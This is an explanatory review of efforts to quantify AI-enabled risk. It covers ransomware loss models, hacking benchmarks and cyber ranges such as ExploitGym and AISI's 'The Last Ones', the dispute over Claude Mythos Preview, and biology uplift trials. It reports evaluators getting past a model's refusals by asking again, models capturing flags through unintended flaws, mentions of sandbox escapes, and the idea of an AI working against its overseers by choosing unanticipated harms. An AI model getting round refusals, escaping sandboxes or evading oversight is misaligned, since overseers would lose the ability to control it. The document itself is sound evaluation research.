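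For small-firm ransomware, the simulated experts' estimates were:

| | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| AI that solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the 2025 range is about 200 times the bottom. The $103 million and the $102 million for a world without AI were also calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher, while the $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses.

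The human panel expected far more harm, and its estimates of the increase could be more than ten times the simulated ones. The two groups differed by only 6% on average on the probabilities of individual steps, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so halving the number of gangs, the attempts and the damage cuts the loss to an eighth. The human average was higher than at least three-quarters of the values in the humans' combined distribution, so a minority of very high estimates had a large effect on it.

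### The independence problem

Multiplying the probabilities of related steps can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half of all firms would fail to keep an attacker out, and half would fail to stop one from moving freely through their networks. If the two failures are independent, the attacker succeeds at both steps at a quarter of firms. But if the same careless half fail at both, the attacker succeeds at half of all firms. With five such steps, multiplying gives about 3%, but the true figure is still 50% if the same firms fail at every step.

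Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for conditional probabilities, meaning how likely an attacker is to complete a step given the AI model's benchmark score and success at the previous step. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid even when the steps are related. In the example, the chance of moving through the network, given that the attacker is already inside, is 1 rather than 0.5. The method works only if experts make this adjustment, which is hard when a step such as moving between machines occurs several times in one attack.

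The chance of success at each step still depends partly on how earlier steps went. The model treats each step as a success or a failure, but an attacker who enters a network clumsily may be easier to catch later. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits these partial successes and failures.

The number of attackers and their success rate are also related, since more gangs will probably join in if attacks become more profitable. In the example with 50 groups, suppose defences are weak in half of all years. In those years 80 groups attack and 16% of attempts succeed, while in the other years 20 groups attack and 4% succeed. The averages are still 50 groups and 10%, but the expected loss is $68 million instead of $50 million.

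Dependence between victims can make very large losses more likely without changing the expected loss. If 1,000 firms each independently have a 1% chance of losing $1 million this year, the expected loss is $10 million. It is also $10 million if they all use the same program and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it costs every firm $1 million. The second situation is much more dangerous for an insurer or a government, because the firms could lose $1 billion in a single year. Touzet and colleagues point out that cyberattacks can cascade across connected systems in this way. Expected loss doesn't reflect this difference, and Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses will exceed a given amount.

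### Defenders, imagined scenarios and false precision

The nine models hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be reasonable over a few months, but it is a serious omission over several years. In the invented example, AI raised the yearly loss to $120 million. If firms then separated their networks, and attackers' chance of reaching the valuable files fell from 0.4 to 0.2, the loss would drop to $60 million, close to its level before AI, though attackers would then adapt.

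The models also assume that all the attackers in a scenario make full use of AI and can get around any safeguards. The results therefore describe what could happen if AI were available to every criminal and defenders did nothing new. They are useful as a stress test but probably overstate the loss in an ordinary year.

Experts may also answer the same question while picturing different attacks. The panel discussed movement inside a network, which an attacker could achieve by exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee. AI might help with tricking employees long before it could help with exploiting flaws. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses a trade-off between narrow and broad questions. Narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step matters, but the combined answers may describe an attack that could never happen.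 A broad question, such as whether the gang will get in at all, lets experts consider every route at once but reveals less about why they disagree.

The figures can also look much more exact than they are. An appendix to the cyber report gives the most likely loss from small-firm ransomware to a hundredth of a cent, but the report does not claim anything like that accuracy and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. It presents comparisons, such as those between attack types, as more promising, but the two scenarios in which losses fell show that comparisons can be misleading too. One remedy is to report broad bands, each covering a factor of ten or so, as in another method that Murray and colleagues describe.

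### Harms that have never occurred

Analysts can start from past attacks when estimating the probability of ransomware, but a catastrophe that has never happened has no past rate, and they may not even have thought of it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against the "Lucretius problem", the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

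One proposal divides the work between two groups. The first writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what goes wrong and where someone could have intervened. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, then estimates how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost. An organising body combines these estimates with those for events that have already happened, publishes the result and commissions another story.

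The proposal's precedent is a US government exercise in which insurers estimated their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The insurers mainly had to estimate what the bomb would cost, not how likely it was. Insurers know a lot about the value of buildings in central Atlanta, but they have much less information for estimating the probability that someone will use AI to make a nerve agent, one of the proposal's examples.

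If underwriters give an event a 1 in 500 chance per year and a cost of $10 billion, it adds $20 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who considers only past events would leave that out. Carpenter and colleagues prove that such an analyst underestimates the risk, but they assume that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If frightening scenarios make underwriters overestimate, adding more of them makes the total less accurate.

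Separating the two groups is meant to prevent this, because underwriters who did not write the story can more easily dismiss it. The useful probability is that of any broadly similar attack, because the exact attack in a story, such as a bomb at one street corner at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, has almost no chance of happening. Somebody still has to decide what counts as similar. If two stories overlap, adding their losses counts some of the same harm twice.

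### Why unintended outcomes are harder to quantify

Small accidents can be easier to count than crimes, because criminals do not publish their failure rates. Suppose a company's agents perform two million tasks a year and wrongly delete a file in 1 task out of 100,000. If one in ten of those deletions isn't noticed in time and does $20,000 of damage, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. The company can check each of these figures against its own records.

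Rare and severe failures are difficult to estimate. If an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a dangerous error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Over two million tasks, that rate would produce about 600 errors. The same model may also run in thousands of companies, so one fault can affect all of them at once.

Analysts can ask how much AI adds to ransomware because ransomware existed before AI. Murray and colleagues note that loss of control has no such baseline. The number of actors and attempts is also unknown. The benchmarks measure whether a model can do something, but analysts need to know how often it would do it without being asked.

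Past rates would be even less useful if an AI system worked against its overseers. Carpenter and colleagues point out that such a system might avoid the harms people have written stories about and choose others. They therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### The case for numbers and the case against

The best argument for using numbers is that they make assumptions easier to challenge. The claim that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware is hard to disprove, but a critic can dispute each figure in an estimate that assumes 10 gangs, 200 attempts and a 6.4% success rate. In a small test of this, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer 12 probabilities with the reasons for them, after secretly altering three of the probabilities and their reasons. The reviewer objected to all three.

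Numbers can also be used to set limits on risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when they are approaching one. It recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link uncertain quantities and let analysts update their estimates as evidence arrives. Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks for the nine attacks they studied.

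Nuclear power offers some encouragement for attempts to estimate such risks. In 1975, a US study estimated the probability of reactor accidents by breaking each accident into steps. Critics attacked its treatment of uncertainty, and the regulator partly withdrew its support in 1979. But the study had also found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had preoccupied regulators. The Three Mile Island accident, a few weeks after the regulator's decision, involved a small leak that operators misread.

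The argument against numbers is that guesses seem more authoritative when stated in dollars. A newspaper or a minister may quote $103 million and leave out the range. A company that wanted to stay below a legal limit could use the simulated experts, while a campaigner could use the human panel and get a figure several times higher, and both could truthfully cite a published method. Experts may also agree on every input but reject the formula used to combine them, and the final number would not show that this was their main disagreement.

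These dangers would matter less if analysts could regularly correct the estimates using data on actual losses. Murray and colleagues suggest that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses do not change, analysts should review the model. The available data may be too erratic to test predictions of smaller effects. The security company Sophos reported that average ransom payments rose 2.6-fold in one year, and a later survey found that they had halved. A tenfold rise caused by AI should be visible against swings of that size, but a doubling might not be.

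## Tests of what AI systems can do: hacking benchmarks and simulated networks

When Murray and colleagues estimated ransomware losses, a model that could solve all 40 of Cybench's hacking puzzles was still hypothetical. By June 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, had more or less reached the top score, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Testers have been building harder tests, with three main designs.

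### Puzzles, exploits and networks

The simplest design is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which testers borrowed from human hacking competitions. They hide a secret piece of text, the "flag", in a small system with a weakness that the model must find and exploit to read the flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has puzzles at four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest suit someone like a data analyst with little security knowledge, and the hardest usually require more than ten years' experience. No model could solve a puzzle at the hardest level before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model had a 73% success rate at that level. But each puzzle tests a few skills in isolation, whereas a break-in at a company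 may take dozens of steps across many machines.

In the second design, the model receives a flaw that somebody has already found and has to turn it into an exploit, a working attack that gives the attacker something useful, such as control of the machine. Many flaws do no more than crash a program, and turning one into an exploit is a separate and often harder job than finding it.

In the third design, testers build a cyber range, a simulated network of machines with weaknesses arranged along a path. The model starts with access to the network and has to work its way to a goal, such as control of a whole company's systems. This design comes closest to the attack chains in threat models, although it covers only their technical part.

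### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of the second kind, collects 898 flaws from real software. Of these, 520 come from ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 from the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. University researchers designed the benchmark, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the design and helped with access to their companies' models.

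For each task, an agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to write an exploit that runs code with privileges the agent should not have. To prove success, it must submit a flag that it could not have read otherwise. A second AI model judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw rather than an easier one. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

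| Model (May 2026) | Tasks solved, standard defences off | Of those, solved again with defences on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

The best model therefore solved 157 tasks (about 17%) without the usual defences and 45 (5%) with them, so both alarming and sceptical accounts can cite the experiment accurately. The ranking of models also depends on the target. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the Linux tasks, which Wang and colleagues consider the hardest, while Mythos Preview solved 12.

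The comparison was not quite even, because Anthropic helped to run the Mythos Preview trials and that model had an extra file of instructions that the others did not. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), describes the prompts as identical. The extra file is unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 157 and 15, but it might explain a gap between 157 and 120.

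Mythos Preview captured the flag another 69 times, and GPT-5.5 another 90, by exploiting a flaw other than the one supplied. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they wanted to compare models on the same flaws. These captures may be stronger evidence of danger than the counted successes, since in some cases the agent abandoned the supplied flaw as useless and searched for another. Some of the other flaws may have been old ones that the models had already learned about.

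GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per counted success once failures are included. That is low compared with the cost of skilled labour.

### A simulated company

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

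OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same range in 2 of 10 attempts a few weeks later (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had given to its partners, and it finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts (Shah, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, 2026). That range includes industrial equipment, and no model had completed it before.

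AISI's figures show that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could finish an attack that no earlier model had finished, but ten attempts are too few to establish that Mythos Preview was better on this cyber range. A result of 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete alone, measured by how long a human would take. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

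### Newer models, and models that anyone can download

The ExploitGym table dates from May 2026, and developers have since replaced the models at the top of it. OpenAI reported 33.7% on ExploitGym for its later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the security vendor Penligent, but gave the model longer runs, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 13% for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, a smaller test that uses 41 flaws in the Chrome engine with defences on, Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%, Mythos Preview 74.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.5% in OpenAI's comparison. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and reported that it was even better at finding flaws (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). OpenAI has moved on to Astra, which it warned about in August. The May scores are best read as a minimum for what the leading models can now do.

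Most of these models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service, where the developer can filter requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it without the developer's supervision, and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. The time it takes open-weight models to match a new ability in closed models is therefore a head start for defenders.

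AISI measured that interval in July 2026. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, roughly matched closed models released four months earlier on the puzzles, and one released nearly seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the larger October number is weak evidence that the gap has widened again. AISI also warned that its figure could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. If a lag of six to seven months applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it in October or November 2026, near the early end of the 6 to 12 months that Cheng and colleagues forecast in May.

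Open-weight models are also cheap and compliant. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the last did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

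### The argument over Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April because of the model's abilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the model produced 181 working exploits, compared with two by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic employees with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

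Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99% of the flaws still had no fix and publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of its unreleased reports so that it could later prove the reports already existed. It also had contractors review 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's talking points uncritically. But Schneier accepted most of the substance. He wrote that the new models do produce effective exploits without human help, that people who were panicking were right about the problem even if nobody could predict the timing, and that the need to prepare was more urgent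 than ever.

Four days later Schneier and David Lie made a more specific complaint in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). They argued that Anthropic had shown a "highlight reel" without disclosing how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. The 89% figure covers severity ratings in the reports that people reviewed, not the share of the raw output that was wrong. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people have to sort through them, which limits its value to an unskilled attacker. Schneier and Lie asked for independent audits and compulsory disclosure of overall performance. They also gave Anthropic credit for what appeared to be an attempt to act responsibly.

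In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, tested whether small, cheap models could detect flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws, so it had a commercial interest in showing that Mythos Preview was not special. Fort gave the models only the relevant piece of code for each flaw. All eight models detected the most prominent one, in the FreeBSD operating system. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small open-weight model worked it out in full, while another classified the code as safe.

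Sceptics cited this result widely, but it showed less than many of them supposed. Locating the flaw is much of the work, and the models were given an excerpt already known to contain it. Fort acknowledged that the experiment did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw by themselves. When Fort gave the models the repaired FreeBSD code after a reader's objection, most of them still reported a flaw. The security company Semgrep tried the whole file instead of the excerpt, and reported in *Needles and haystacks* that no model found the flaw. The models became reliable only when the prompt described how that particular flaw worked.

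AISLE responded with a better test, which Fort described in *System Over Model*. A simple program passes every file to a cheap model, first for a summary, then to search for flaws, then for several rounds of sceptical review. With this program, five of the six models found the FreeBSD flaw in at least two of three tries without being pointed to the right lines, and they mostly did not flag the repaired version. Fort then ran the program over the whole FreeBSD core, about 35,000 files. It flagged hundreds of possible flaws. People and coding assistants examined the 30 or 40 most promising and found several that were real and previously unreported. AISLE's scans and tests for this work cost under $100 in total. The difference from Semgrep's result suggests that the program around a model can matter as much as the model.

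### What later evidence did to each side

The evidence on exploits mostly supports Anthropic's claims. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, which put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. On ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 of the 41 cases, while no other model did so in any case with the same set-up. Anthropic ran those trials, but the researchers who built the benchmark checked the transcripts. Fort had allowed for this result and had named inventive exploit-building as the area where Mythos Preview stood apart.

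AISLE's case has held up better on finding flaws. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed, and in May 2026 the number was 262% above its 2025 level. The increase may not reflect a leap in ability, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and a search with that much funding might have found many of the same flaws with older models. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

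Schneier and Lie doubted that Mythos Preview was unique, and GPT-5.5 soon came close to it on many tests. Epoch AI attributes this partly to testers having used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already near the maximum score. Schneier and Lie also asked for Mythos Preview's overall rate of false alarms. They have had only a partial answer, from Cloudflare and the curl maintainers, who reported few false alarms. Epoch AI thinks this may be the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws.

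Anthropic's announcement was largely true about exploits, even if it was also good marketing. Benchmarks can't show whether the company wanted publicity. The sceptics had a stronger argument when they objected to a company being the only judge of its own product.

### Why a high score can overstate the threat

AISI's ranges have no defenders watching the network, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and said it could not be sure about well-defended ones. Mistakes also matter little in ExploitGym, where an agent that crashes its target can request a fresh copy and try again.

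Repeated attempts can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If a model succeeds in 30% of runs and the runs are independent, an attacker who can make ten attempts unnoticed has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure alerts the defenders and they shut the attacker out, the chance stays at 30%. Some published scores count the best of several attempts, so the same model can look much more dangerous under one scoring rule than under another.

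Testers also remove safeguards, because they want to measure what the model can do rather than what its filters allow. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's ordinary filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had taken a single action. The researchers did not try to disguise their requests, though a determined attacker would. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but that Fable 5, the public version, passes suspicious hacking requests to a weaker model, while vetted defenders get the full abilities. A score for Mythos 5 is therefore weak evidence of what the public can do with Fable 5. With open-weight models, the public gets much the same abilities that testers measure.

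Tests built on known flaws also give the model part of the answer. ExploitGym supplies the flaw, so it doesn't test the search for one, and a model may remember old flaws from its training data. Carlini and colleagues moved to zero-days partly because a model cannot have memorised them. Yet exploits for known flaws can still do a lot of damage. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that much real harm comes from flaws whose fixes many owners have not yet installed. Finding out how far criminals actually use AI to exploit such flaws requires records of misuse, because benchmarks do not measure it.

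### Why a low score can understate it

A model may fail a test because the tester gave it too little time, money or guidance. AISI limited each run on a simulated network to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. In ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues extended the time limit from two hours to six for two models. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks without levelling off. An evaluator who stopped after half an hour would have missed much of the difference between them.

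Models can also fail for reasons other than inability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer ExploitGym tasks than the older Opus 4.6, and in the transcripts it often gave up early after deciding that a flaw was unusable. GPT-5.4 declined 36 tasks on safety grounds. In April, Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result gives almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

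Some tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that they thought 60 to 70% of the flaws could lead to a full exploit with defences off. Mythos Preview solved 17% of all the tasks, which on that estimate would be about 27% of the solvable ones. Different models also solved different tasks. Together they solved 239 across all runs, including the six-hour ones, so an attacker with access to several models could do better than any one row of the table suggests.

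These errors do not predictably cancel out. A test without defenders overstates the danger a model poses to a bank, while a two-hour limit understates the danger to a small clinic whose attackers have all week. A score is more informative about a specific threat model whose conditions match the test's than about how well an AI system can hack in general.

### The same skills in defenders' hands

Defenders can use exploits as well as searches for flaws, because a working exploit helps them judge which flaws are urgent. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, which used the model to search their own and open-source software for flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models of this kind had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands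 Mythos 5 for Security Audits* that Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to more companies' security teams in August, on condition that people review the results.

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They cite the example of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they are now a routine part of defence. Schneier also thought defenders had the advantage for now, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is easier than finding it and then building an exploit, but he expected that advantage to shrink as stronger models became widely available.

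Defenders also have to get the fix onto people's machines. Schneier and Lie worry about hospital devices, industrial controls and regional banks, whose software is less familiar both to the models and to the companies that got early access. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so even users of a major browser can be at risk until they receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had produced working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

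## Trials of whether AI helps people carry out an attack

A test score measures what a model can do by itself, but most misuse also involves a person, who has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the work. This matters most in biology, where people do much of the work by hand. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, said it was still unclear whether such a model would let a beginner do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

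### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial is designed like a medical trial. Researchers recruit people who resemble the threat actors they worry about, often beginners, and randomly divide them into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use AI. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups are about equally able and motivated, so a large difference in success probably comes from the AI. The first group has internet access because any measure of uplift must compare AI with the next best tools.

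Researchers cannot ask participants to make a weapon, so they set substitute tasks. Some studies ask for a written plan, which experts grade. Others set laboratory work that requires similar skills but uses harmless materials. As in the hacking tests, researchers often remove the model's safeguards. None of these tasks fully reproduces a real attack. A written plan does not show whether its writer could carry it out, and students paid by the hour have different motives from terrorists.

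### The first planning exercises

In January 2024, the US policy research institute RAND published the results of an exercise in which 36 people, ranging from novices to experts, planned a biological attack. All of them had the internet, and some also had one of two AI models. Graders found no significant difference in quality between the plans written with AI and those written without it. Plans written with one model scored slightly lower than those written with the internet alone, and plans written with the other slightly higher. The models sometimes refused to help, so the exercise tested their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

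OpenAI's study of GPT-4, published the same month, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, using a version of the model that refused less. AI raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. If the pattern was real, the experts benefited more, contrary to the usual worry that AI would mainly help novices.

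### The trial behind Anthropic's stricter safeguards

A year later, a trial of Claude Opus 4 showed a much larger difference. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much, though every participant still made critical mistakes.

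Anthropic had concluded in its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, while five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the danger. That was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic gave both groups' averages a margin of 13 percentage points either way, and at the extremes the uplift could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The trial also could not have shown a fivefold uplift over the internet group's average of 25%, because a perfect score would have been only four times as high.

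The company therefore released Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these aim to make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional". Ho and Berg (2025) quoted that phrase in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, where they asked how well such tests measure the real danger. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for similar reasons. Few of them had run trials with people. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

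### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work instead of plans. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The research group Active Site ran the trial from June to August 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. Participants worked without human guidance in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks together resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease.

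All participants had the same four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician assigned 77 of them to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main comparison in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

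The main comparison was the share of people who completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people completed it with AI and five without.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence: researchers' assumption beforehand | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Core sequence: forecast by specialists and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Core sequence: actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Growing cells (one of the three tasks): actual result | 55.3% | 68.8% |
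| Growing cells: people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Of the three actual results, only the last shows a statistically significant difference. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the planned comparison had produced few successes, so it is weaker evidence than one registered in advance.

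### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

If AI doubles people's chance of success from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group would typically have 5 successes without AI and 10 with it.

If AI made no difference and 15 of the 200 people succeeded anyway, luck alone would put 10 or more of those 15 in the AI group about one time in seven. Researchers usually call a result significant only if luck would produce it less than one time in 20, which here would require 12 of the 15 successes to be in the AI group. They would therefore report the typical result of a real doubling as "no significant difference". If AI instead raised success from 40% to 80%, also a doubling, 200 people would be more than enough to show it.

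Far fewer people succeeded in the trial by Hong and colleagues than they had planned for. They calculated afterwards that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At these rates, that doubling would be a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. Their main result is statistically compatible with anything from AI cutting success to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

The result is much harder to reconcile with a very large effect, so the trial offers some reassurance about novices using the models of mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 result was well below fivefold.

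### Why the gains are larger on a computer

The same generation of models helped novices much more with computer tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

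The design was less rigorous than Active Site's because ten participants alternated between using AI and not using it in a fixed order, and only the other 47 were randomly assigned to a condition. The multiplier is also a poor measure of how competent people became. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, which would mean people with AI still got most answers wrong.

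One reason these results differ from those in the laboratory is that a model can do a written task by itself. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so some novices would have done better to copy the model's answer. Novices in the laboratory had to do the physical work themselves and tell the model what they were seeing, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text does.

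A large gain in planning can also be hard to detect in a laboratory trial. Suppose AI triples a novice's chance of choosing the right plan, from 20% to 60%, but only 5% of novices can carry out the manual steps. Overall success also triples, but only from 1% to 3%. In a trial with 75 people per group, that would mean about one success without AI and two with it.

Some of the AI's advice in the Active Site trial was also wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as passing that step because they requested the right materials. Many of them had requested wrong materials as well, and the notebooks showed that only 29 people used the right materials and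 method in their final attempt. Because only 12 people completed the task, the original count had made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

Of the 29 people who got the planning right, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 21% of all 56 participants. The 41% probably overstates how well everyone would have done with correct advice, since those who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, bad advice explains much of the failure, and developers can improve advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions.

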